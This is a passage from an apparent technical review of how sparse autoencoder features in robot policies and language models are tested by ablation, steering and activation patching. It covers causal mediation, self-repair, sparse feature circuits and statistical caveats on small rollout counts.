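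| Selected feature, 30 earlier steps where it was most active | 58.3% |
| Selected feature, whole rollout | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

Success rates can also hide real changes. When Jin and colleagues ablated selected features in OpenVLA, the arm's path moved by an average of 4.47 cm even when both the edited and the unedited robot succeeded. Ablating random features moved it by 1.84 cm. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) found a similar problem when comparing policies. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.0% of LIBERO rollouts and π0.5 in 96.6%, but π0.5 displaced the other objects on the table about 19 times as far.

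### What the features respond to

Swann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, sampled 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and judged 95 (79%) interpretable. People viewed each feature's activity alongside the camera images and counted the feature as interpretable if its activity consistently lined up with a recognisable event or visual state, such as the gripper closing on an object. These judgements are based on examples and do not include a score for how well a written label predicts activity in new episodes.

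The study also asked whether features are general or memorised, meaning tied to a particular episode or scene. The researchers labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a classifier to them. For LIBERO it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active. The other three numbers are averages over those episodes: o is how many times the feature switches on, a is its peak activation, and r is the length of each active stretch as a share of the episode. Take a feature with a peak of 0.5 that switches on twice per episode in 99% of episodes, for a tenth of the episode each time. Its probability of being general is 0.83. A feature with the same peak that switches on once, in 2% of episodes, and stays on for 80% of the episode gets 0.09.

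By this measure, 97.4% of the features in π0.5's backbone were memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89.2% after training on DROID, a larger and more varied collection of robot recordings. The figure for OpenVLA was 99.6%. The difference between datasets is more informative than the percentages. The classifier was 97% to 100% accurate in cross-validation, but the hand-labelled set left out ambiguous features, so its accuracy on borderline cases is largely unknown. A feature for a rare object can also look memorised only because few episodes contain the object.

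Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the high share of memorised features depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame before training the SAE, and people then interpreted the features by inspection. Ahmed and colleagues train on each token separately and fix a list of concepts before looking at any activations. Some concepts describe the present state ("the bowl is grasped") and others the next decision ("the gripper closes next"). Their procedure then has three steps:

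1. On one set of frames, find the concepts that pass minimum levels of precision and recall for a feature.
2. Choose the one with the highest recall as the feature's label.
3. Keep the label fixed and check that it passes the same minimums on held-out episodes, with no single episode supplying too many of the activations.

Many SAE features passed, but individual neurons, single coordinates and random directions in the same policy yielded no such labels. This is the best evidence so far that some robot features are interpretable. It is consistent with the finding that most features are memorised, because an SAE with thousands of features can contain many general ones even if they are a small share.

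Ahmed and colleagues use the labelled features to detect failures during a rollout. On π0.5, their detector had an AUC of 0.991 and half as many false alarms as one that used the full activations, which had an AUC of 0.988. The features therefore add little to overall accuracy, but they let the detector report which of them contributed to an alarm. For example, if "gripper closes next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, it reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. Interpretable features are enough for detecting failures, but this explanation also assumes that "gripper closes next" is part of how the policy decides to close the gripper.

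Mai and colleagues look for features that predict what will happen. They compare ordinary VLA models with world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change, and sort SAE features into memorised, reactive and predictive. One measure finds the closest match between an active feature's direction and the model's representations over the next several steps. Predictive features were clearest in the design that predicts future images before choosing an action. But scenes often change slowly, so a feature that describes the present may also match the near future. These comparisons can support the claim that features are interpretable, but they don't test whether the policy's actions depend on them.

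### Ablation and task success

Jin and colleagues use the robot's movements to choose which features to ablate. They reduce the path of the robot's hand to a few key moments by finding the fewest points that straight lines can join while staying close to the path. They group moments that look alike and recur in at least half of a task's rollouts, such as the release of an object. They then rank features by how sharply their activity rises, falls or spikes around these events. They ablate the top five features in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one at a time and for the whole rollout. The table gives average success rates for selected layers.

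| Part of the model | No edit | Event-ranked features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, ablating the event-ranked features was much more harmful than ablating either random features or the most active ones, so high activity alone is unlikely to explain the effect. In the action expert, ablating any of the most active features was at least as harmful as ablating an event-ranked one. The random features there were not matched in activity, so the result may show only that the robot stops working when something large is removed from the action expert.

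Ablating one backbone feature at a time had barely any effect. The backbone still matters, since ablating 16 random features together at its first layer cut the success rate on one suite from 98% to 8%.

Jin and colleagues also compared edits of equal size. They reduced the selected feature to 60% of its activation and, for comparison, moved the activation equally far along other directions. In layer 17 of the action expert, editing the SAE feature lowered the success rate from 99% to 77%, while editing along a random direction lowered it to 89%. The control was demanding because they had picked the random direction from 64 candidates for how well it tracked the events. The size of the edit therefore does not fully explain the feature's effect. But a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, lowered success to 79.5%, almost as much as the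 SAE feature. In OpenVLA, no edit of this size had a clear effect, so there is still no size-matched comparison for the damage from full ablation in that model.

The ablations are weaker evidence of what the features mean. Jin and colleagues chose 30 features for events in particular tasks and suppressed each one on its own task and on a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the original tasks and 17.3 points on the others. In π0.5, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. Labels that tie these features to events in a single task are therefore probably too narrow.

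The effect in the action expert did recur with new SAEs. For each of three SAEs trained from different seeds, ablating its own top three features lowered success on new starting states by an average of 67 to 89 points, depending on the SAE. However, at most two of the top five features matched between any two SAEs, so the large effects recurred but often came from different features. The study supports the claim that some features in OpenVLA and π0.5 are action-relevant, with the best controls in π0.5's action expert.

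### Ablations that appear to do nothing

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran more than 420,000 rollouts on six robot policies and trained SAEs on five of them. They found features for 79 distinct concepts, or 82 if names that appear in two categories count twice. To choose a feature for a concept such as "open" or "bowl", they scored each feature by the standardised difference in its activation between tasks with and without the concept, multiplied by how often the feature was active.

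In π0.5, the top feature for each concept tested perfectly separated the tasks that involve the concept from those that don't. But the suite had only ten tasks, so a feature could do this by chance. A feature that ranked the tasks at random would put the two "open" tasks at the top once in 45 tries, and each SAE has thousands of features to choose from. New tasks would be a much better test of a feature's label.

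Ablating single features often had no effect on success. The share of concept-task pairs with zero effect varied from 28% to 92% between models.

| Model | Success rate without edits | Pairs with zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 82% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 59% |
| π0.5 | 90% | 54% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 28% |

Grant and colleagues interpret the zero effects as a sign that several features carry the same concept. That is plausible, but features the policy doesn't use would also have zero effect.

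Chance may also explain part of the difference between models. Suppose an ablation does nothing, and an experimenter compares five rollouts with it to five independent rollouts without it. The two groups will have the same number of successes 64% of the time if the true success rate is 95%, but only 26% of the time if it is 67%. The more reliable policies in the table tend to have more zero effects. Chance can't be the whole explanation, because within SmolVLA the suite with the highest success rate had no zero effects. Still, with only a few rollouts, a zero or nonzero change is weak evidence about whether a feature matters.

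Large effects are easier to distinguish from noise. In most layers of the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of the ablations lowered success by 50 points or more. In almost every layer of the other three models, fewer than 10% did. Grant and colleagues report random controls only for other experiments, in which they edited whole activations or steered the policy's goal. The single-feature ablations therefore show that removing some features can disable a policy, but not that removing concept features does more damage than removing others of similar activity.

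A comparison using features selected by Grant and colleagues distinguishes interpretability from action relevance. On LIBERO's object suite, ablating features selected for concepts left π0.5's success rate at 93%, while ablating features selected for their correlation with motor commands lowered it by 14 points.

### Changing how the robot moves

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with two features, testing each on three tasks. The first feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Steering with it made the robot approach the object and then hover over it. The second is active while the robot carries an object. Steering with it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one case the robot pushed a basket out of the way. An arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to produce such specific behavior in line with the features' apparent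 meanings. But the main results include no comparison with random directions of the same size, so the evidence for action relevance is suggestive.

Jin and colleagues measured a smaller change in movement, with controls. Amplifying one π0.5 feature by half raised the maximum height of a bowl by 0.9 cm on average, and 29 of 30 rollouts still succeeded. The bowl rose 2.2 cm higher than when they amplified a random feature by the same factor. Ablating the feature made all 30 rollouts fail. Together, these results resemble the evidence for a causal mediator, but many ablations in the action expert stop the robot from working, so the failures don't show that this feature specifically controls lifting. When the robot received an unrelated instruction, amplifying the feature did not raise the bowl higher than usual. In an earlier screen, a randomly sampled feature had raised a bowl by 6.1 cm, so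 a feature can affect lifting without a high event ranking.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA by fixing the relevant feature at a set multiple of its recorded maximum throughout the rollout. For 12 of the 14, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the labelled direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features at the same magnitude did not steer the arm. Together with the held-out labels, these results make a strong case that the 12 features are both interpretable and action-relevant. Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that the policy acts through the features, which steering alone can't establish.

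Grant and colleagues used patching to test what information the activations carry. They recorded π0.5's action-expert activations during one task and copied them into the model while it performed another. The robot's commands followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. With random directions of the same size, they did so in about 46% of 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance. On a physical arm, patching produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random directions produced it in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the patched robot went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

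These percentages measure the direction of the commands or the path, not whether the robot completed the recorded task. They also depend on whether near-ties are counted. For X-VLA, 99.8% of the commands followed the recorded task when near-ties were excluded, but only 39.5% when they were included.

The patching experiment provides strong causal evidence about the whole activation, but it does not identify any SAE feature that carries the plan. In a smaller experiment that tests SAE features more directly, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and steered π0.5's backbone with a direction built from 32 SAE features. The robot completed the intended task in 64 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 74 with a direction computed without the SAE. This result supports calling the 32 features action-relevant as a group.

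### Choosing actions by their features

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested whether a feature that tracks successful behaviour could serve as a reward, with the robot preferring actions that activate it. The robot policy was Octo, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In a simulator, Octo's SAE features tracked the task and its phases and were selective for local actions. In a small pilot, they were also associated with success.

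The researchers then sampled several candidate action chunks at a time and had the robot carry out the one with the highest feature-based reward. The chosen chunks scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not succeed more often. All methods ran on the same four episode seeds, which set the starting conditions.

| Method | Successful episode seeds |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 of 4 |
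| Manual sampler without reranking | 3 of 4 |
| Choosing chunks by SAE features | 1 of 4 |
| Choosing chunks by random features | 1 of 4 |
| Choosing chunks at random | 1 of 4 |

The difference between three successes and one is much weaker evidence than it looks. Fisher's exact test takes the total of four successes in eight rollouts as given and asks how they would be divided by chance. The probability that the manual sampler gets k of them is

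C(4, k) × C(4, 4 − k) / C(8, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k from 0 to 4, this gives 1/70, 16/70, 36/70, 16/70 and 1/70. The two-sided p-value adds up every outcome that is no more likely than the observed one, k = 3:

p = (1 + 16 + 16 + 1)/70 = 34/70 ≈ 0.49

A split at least this uneven would therefore occur about half the time if the two methods were equally good. Even the larger gap between Octo's normal procedure, with four successes, and the feature-based choice, with one, gives p = 0.14. With four rollouts per method, only four successes against none would be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03). Pairing the results by episode seed doesn't make the three-to-one split significant, since an exact paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.5.

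The experiment shows that a high feature-based reward doesn't guarantee success, because three rollouts failed despite it. It can't show that choosing actions by features makes the robot worse, or that it never helps. With one success in four rollouts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 1% to 81%. If the true success rates were 75% and 25%, an experimenter would need roughly 20 rollouts per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

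The two random methods did as badly as the feature-based one, so switching between candidate chunks may itself disrupt the robot's movement. Octo's features were associated with tasks and phases, which is some evidence that they are interpretable. The experiment doesn't test whether they are action-relevant in the sense used here, because the researchers selected among the policy's outputs and left its internal features unchanged.

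## Causal mediator: combining ablation with steering or patching

A feature is a causal mediator if some of the input's effect on the output passes through it in the unedited model. The formal definitions come from causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the paths it takes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used it to study gender bias in language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies interpretability research by the kind of mediator it uses.

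### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take two inputs, x, which produces the behaviour, and x′, which does not. Let Y(x) be the output on x, and let M(x) be the feature's value there. Y(x, M(x′)) is the output on x when an experimenter gives the feature the value it has on x′. Then

total effect = Y(x) − Y(x′)

indirect effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

direct effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that passes through the feature, and the direct effect is the rest. In the invented city example, the probability of a country name is 0.62 after "Lyon," and 0.02 after "June,", so the total effect is 0.60. If the feature is inactive on "June", patching its "June" value into the "Lyon" sentence is the same edit as setting it to zero, which lowers the probability to 0.25. The indirect effect is therefore 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37, and the direct effect is 0.25 −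 0.02 = 0.23.

An experimenter can also patch the other way, putting the "Lyon" value into the "June" sentence:

indirect effect, starting from x′ = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

This is 0.40 − 0.02, or 0.38. Researchers call the first kind of patching noising, because it spoils a run that works, and the second kind denoising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising estimate equals the denoising estimate plus an interaction:

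interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

The interaction measures how much the feature's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For the city feature, it is only −0.01. The interaction is zero if everything after the feature is linear, and it tends to be small if the two inputs are nearly the same.

The difference between the noising and denoising estimates can be large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by both estimates. On subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John completion task, the correlation was 0.51 when the second prompt differed more heavily from the first. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so a researcher who used only noising would have picked out quite different heads from one who used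 only denoising.

### What each intervention tests

Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature on a given input. It can give a false positive for mediation when the model needs the feature but the feature doesn't carry the difference between inputs. Suppose later layers rely on a feature that is equally active on every English sentence. Ablating it could stop the model from answering "France", but it does not mediate the difference between "Lyon" and "June", because its value is the same for both and patching it from one to the other changes nothing.

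Steering tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour. It can produce false positives by setting the feature to values it never takes on natural inputs. For example, if the output is max(M₂, M₁ − 5) and M₁ never exceeds 3 on natural inputs, M₁ never affects the output on those inputs, but steering M₁ to 10 raises the output to at least 5.

Patching tests whether the feature's natural values account for the difference in the model's behavior between two inputs. It avoids both of these errors, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a patch can still succeed through components that are dormant in the unedited model.

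### Two small models

Two models, each with two features M₁ and M₂, show why one test is not enough. Both features are 1 on the input that produces the behaviour and 0 on the other input. The first model outputs max(M₁, M₂), so either feature is enough to produce the behaviour, while the second outputs min(M₁, M₂), so both are needed. The table adds a third model that outputs the average of the two features.

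| Output | Both features on | M₁ ablated | Both off, M₁ patched to 1 | Effect of ablation | Effect of patching | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(M₁, M₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| min(M₁, M₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (M₁ + M₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the max model, ablating M₁ changes nothing because M₂ is still on, while patching M₁'s "on" value into a run where both are off produces the full effect. In the min model, the results are reversed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same pattern with logical OR and AND gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, that denoising does the reverse, and that each method recovers components whose effects add.

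GPT-2 small contains both patterns. Its name mover heads copy the right name to the output, and its backup name mover heads copy it instead when the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup heads have low noising scores because of a negative interaction, as M₁ does in the max model. The heads that detect the repeated name are closer to the min model, with denoising scores near zero because they affect the output only when other heads are also active.

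A feature that passes both tests has an effect that doesn't depend entirely on the state of the rest of the model. But M₁ fails this standard in both the max and the min model, even though M₁ and M₂ together mediate the whole effect. Passing only one test is therefore a reason to test more features together. If only patching has an effect, the experimenter should look for a backup and ablate both. If only ablation has an effect, the patch may need a second feature.

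Separate ablations can't find the backup, however many prompts they use. In the max model, the output is 1 with both features on, with only M₁ on and with only M₂ on. A model that always outputs 1 would give the same data. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, generalise this point and propose a test with four runs. If A and B are the normal outputs of two components and A′ and B′ their replacements, the test computes

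[Y(A′, B′) − Y(A′, B)] − [Y(A, B′) − Y(A, B)]

The interaction between A and B is the change in B's effect when A changes. In the max model, replacing B with 0 changes the output by 0 − 1 = −1 if A is also replaced with 0, and by 1 − 1 = 0 if A is left alone, so the interaction is −1. Kadu and colleagues tested one pair of connected heads in GPT-2's name circuit and found that changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met the study's criteria for a small change in all eight templates. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads is unresolved.

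### What to put in the feature's place

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because it has no strength to tune. The experimenter indeed chooses no strength, but the edit still has one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every replacement value v on a common scale. If a unit has the value a on a prompt and a′ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, the dose is

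λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The unedited prompt has a dose of 1. A dose of 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 is a full patch from the other prompt.

If a feature's value is 8 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, setting it to zero on the first prompt gives a dose of −1, the same as a patch. If the values are 8 and 6, zero ablation gives a dose of −7 on the first prompt, far beyond a full reversal, and +7 on the second, which exaggerates the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Setting the feature to its average of 7 gives a dose of 0 on both prompts. Zero ablation is therefore reasonable for features that are inactive on one of the two prompts and risky for features that are active on both.

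The effect of mean ablation depends on which texts are used to compute the average. Using the average over a set of similar prompts keeps the information they share, such as grammar, and removes what distinguishes them. A rare feature's average activation over ordinary web text is close to zero, so using that average is nearly the same as zero ablation.

### The error term and the token position

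When an edit drops the SAE error term, the measured effect includes damage from imperfect reconstruction. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several steering methods on four language models and found that edits often made the text less coherent. Its SAE edits rebuild the activation from the features alone, so some of the lost coherence may come from the missing error term rather than the steering.

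The position matters because a model can hold the same information at several tokens. By a late layer, attention may already have copied "this is a city" from "Lyon" to the comma after it. Ablating the feature at "Lyon" would then leave that copy intact, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

Intervening at every position rules out this explanation for a null result. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features in an image classifier. Suppressing a feature only where it was most active had almost no effect. Suppressing it everywhere slightly weakened the evidence for the classifier's answer in some cases but never changed the answer. Redundancy could still explain that result, or the classifier may barely use these features.

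### Single features and groups

Ablating features together can help separate these explanations, but the result needs careful interpretation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on gene activity in cells, ablating two related features together affected later features less than the sum of their separate effects. The median ratio of the joint effect to that sum was 0.74, and none of 20 pairs had a joint effect larger than the sum.

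The study calls this redundancy, but ablating each feature separately was enough to detect its effect. A ratio below 1 means that the features' effects overlap. In the min model, for example, the two separate ablations and the joint ablation each have an effect of 1, so the ratio is 0.5. Separate ablations miss the redundancy in the max model, where each has an effect of 0 but the joint ablation has an effect of 1, which exceeds their sum.

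When features back each other up, removing one can have little effect even though removing them all has a clear one. The three features of the Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed are closer to this pattern. Removing them together filled recipes with placeholder codes, but removing one at a time rarely did.

Ablating a larger group can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads alone, so also ablating the other 118 partly restored the difference. A group ablation with a small effect may therefore have removed some features that support the behaviour and others that oppose it.

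The number of features a group needs can also vary by concept. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) ablated and patched sets of SAE features for different emotions, layer by layer. Fear seems to rely on a few features with strong effects, while disgust is spread more widely and overlaps with the features for anger. A single-feature test would therefore be more likely to miss a mediator of disgust than one of fear. Patching changed the answer to the target emotion more often in later layers. But fewer layers remain to counteract a later patch, so this doesn't show that the later features matter more in the unedited model.

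### Compensation after ablation

Later components can also offset an ablation without being backups. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit difference and a later component subtracts half of what the feature adds. Ablating the feature removes the 2 but also stops the subtraction of 1, so the logit difference falls by only 1.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early study of such self-repair, distinguishes the two numbers. The total effect of an edit, here 1, includes the responses of later components. The direct effect, here 2, is measured with those components held at their original values. ("Direct" here means the route from the component to the output, but in mediation analysis it means routes that avoid the component.) Whether ablation will stop a behaviour depends on the total effect, but a small total effect doesn't show that the feature contributes little.

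Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is mostly of this kind. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false and found that a core of one or two neurons in each model carries 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose applied to the core and measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions at each dose.

As the researchers changed the core's signal, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later parts followed a straight line with a slope clearly different from zero. If these parts were backups that switch on after damage, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others, with a median error of 9% of the range of the response. Of the 68 parts, 52 changed in the opposite direction to the core. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B already opposed the verdict in the unedited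 model, with a contribution of −2.1, which rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

A straight line with a negative slope does not rule out a backup, however. In the max model, if an experimenter holds M₁ at a value t between 0 and 1, the contribution of M₂ is

max(t, 1) − max(t, 0) = 1 − t

This is also a straight line that falls as M₁ rises, although M₂ contributes nothing when M₁ is fully on. The better evidence for standing opposition is that the featured neuron in each of the four models opposed the verdict before anyone changed the core. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line with a negative slope, but that alone fits either account.

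The study covers neurons, heads and directions computed from the weights, and mainly one task, so it is unknown how often later components oppose SAE features in this way. It still gives experimenters a way to check whether a later component was opposing the feature all along, by measuring that component's contribution before and after the ablation.

### The case for steering without ablation

*Many Are My Names*, the study of personas in Gemma 3 4B, avoids ablating single features because other features or tokens may carry the same information. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers associated with it.

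Both reasons are sound, but the check would have given the same result if the model did not use those features. Ablating related features together, at every relevant token, would help show whether the model uses them.

Steering in both directions revealed effects that amplification alone would have missed. For example, suppressing some features for vivid storytelling made a model that was playing a role comment on that role as an AI assistant would. But the edits added or subtracted twice the feature's peak activation, which is outside its natural range. Depending on the layer, 40% to 72% of random directions also passed the study's test for a consistent effect, though none of them produced the assistant-like behaviour. There is therefore good evidence that the assistant features are action-relevant, but it remains untested whether the unedited model uses them to determine who is speaking.

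### Steering strength

Researchers measure steering strength on different scales, so a strength of 2 in one paper may be far stronger than a strength of 2 in another. The persona study adds a multiple of the feature's own peak activation, while Bhalla and colleagues set the feature to a multiple of the largest activation of any feature at that token. If the feature's peak is 10 and the strongest feature at the token activates at 40, a strength of 2 adds 20 on the first scale and sets the feature to 80 on the second. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compare methods by how far each edit moves the activation, and plot success against the coherence of the text. In their comparison, asking for the topic in the prompt did better than the internal edits.

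The effect of steering can also change in kind as the strength rises. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs. The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, for instance. Other features were less predictable:

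| Feature's label | Prompt | Result at each strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | 0: baseball; 1: soccer; 2: tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 0: a margarita; 5: coffee; 6: hot tea, then coffee; 8: hot tea, with the grammar starting to fail |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0: hummingbird; 2, 5 and 10: American robin |

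The effect of steering also depended on the layer and the context. Steering worked best in the middle layers, while in early layers it tended to produce chaotic text and in late layers it had little effect. Suppressing a feature labelled "references to coffee" made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral, apparently because the feature responds to the letters "coff".

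These are selected examples, all generated with one random seed, so they can't show how often steering goes wrong. Any small disturbance might also have caused the change from baseball to soccer. But the examples do show that success at one strength doesn't guarantee success at the next. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a related problem with features labelled as disclaimers about being an AI. Steering them could switch Qwen into a contemplative voice and Gemma into a collective "we".

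### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give one of the fullest tests of SAE features as mediators. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They treat every SAE feature at every token as a separate node in the model's computation. The SAE errors are nodes too, so together the nodes add up to the original model.

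For each node, they estimate the effect of patching in its value from the other prompt:

indirect effect = m(x, with the node set to its value on x′) − m(x)

where m is the logit difference between the two verb forms. They estimate this by attribution, with gradients averaged over ten points between the two values. They keep the nodes with an estimated effect above a threshold, and estimate the connections between them in a similar way. The noising and denoising rankings of attention heads nearly coincided on this task in GPT-2 small, so the direction of patching probably matters little here.

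The resulting circuit, C, then faces two tests on new prompts. The first sets everything outside the circuit to its average and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(whole model) − m(∅)]

Here m(∅) is the score when every node is set to its average. If the whole model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. The second test, completeness, ablates the circuit and keeps everything else, and the faithfulness of what is left should be close to zero.

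The two tests detect different omissions. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a minimal faithful circuit includes only one input of each OR gate, because one is enough to sustain the behaviour. A complete circuit must include every input, because any left out would sustain the behaviour after the circuit is ablated.

About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour. Explaining half of it with neurons instead of features took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison favours the features, because each error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, faithfulness fell sharply, so an important part of the computation depended on what the SAEs had missed. This objection applies less to the completeness result,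 because ablating only a few nodes eliminated the behaviour even with every error term in place. Eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The faithfulness figures leave out the first third of each circuit, where features tend to respond to specific words that don't recur in the test prompts. The circuits that people read and explained were also much less faithful, with a score of 0.21 for both the 86-node Pythia circuit and the 223-node Gemma circuit. The published account, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others promote the matching verb, is based on these circuits, which preserve about a fifth of the behaviour.

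Marks and colleagues also used ablation to change what a classifier relies on. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. A person then read the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of biographies, where 50% accuracy on gender means the classifier ignores gender.

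| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Chosen features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Chosen features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |

The random control is weak because the random features were not matched to the removed ones in activity. The retrained classifier is better evidence, because it barely used gender even though it learned from the same biased biographies, where gender would have worked just as well as profession. The removed features seem to have carried most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use. This strongly supports the group as a mediator of the bias, although it doesn't show that each feature was necessary.

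### Tests against a supervised dictionary

An SAE can fail a causal test because its features are poor or because the test is too hard. To distinguish these explanations, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, run the same tests on features computed from known attributes of each prompt. They use the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified the attributes the model uses: the name that appears once, the name that repeats, and which comes first.

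For each value of these attributes, their supervised feature is the average activation on prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. For "Mary" as the right answer, this is

u = E[h | answer is Mary] − E[h]

Adding the three relevant features to the overall average gives a reconstruction ĥ, which can be compared directly with an SAE's reconstruction. Each edit covers a whole group of attention heads with the same role, because editing one head has a weaker effect.

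The sufficiency test replaces h with ĥ and divides the resulting logit difference by the normal one, which averages about 3.3. If the reconstruction gives 2.64, its score is 0.80. The necessity test removes what the features explain and keeps the error:

h′ = E[h] + (h − ĥ)

If the features contain everything the task needs, this should do as much damage as replacing h with its average. The necessity score is

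1 − |g(error kept) − g(mean ablation)| / |g(unedited) − g(mean ablation)|

where g is the average logit difference. Suppose mean ablation lowers g from 3.3 to 0.3, but g is 0.9 when the error remains. The score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.80, because the error still carries a fifth of the effect.

The supervised features and ordinary SAEs trained only on activations from this task did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. Since the supervised features passed, the general SAEs did poorly because of their own shortcomings, not because the tests were too hard. This matters because most published SAEs are trained on general text.

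Sufficiency and necessity describe the whole reconstruction, so a further test changes individual features. To change a prompt's answer from "John" to "Mary", the test removes one SAE feature and adds one from a prompt whose answer is "Mary". The edit is accurate if the model's next word matches its next word after patching in the true "Mary" activation. The test also measures how much of the original reconstruction the edit removed, because an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and positions could otherwise pass by swapping the entire activation.

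Ordinary SAEs trained on the task were clearly worse than the supervised features at these edits. Two newer designs, gated and TopK, were competitive with the supervised features, especially when the procedure could use any active feature. An SAE with random, frozen directions did much worse, so training the directions helped. The newer designs were less competitive when the procedure had to choose features by how well they matched the name or position, as a person choosing from labels would.

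## When a successful intervention misidentifies the mechanism

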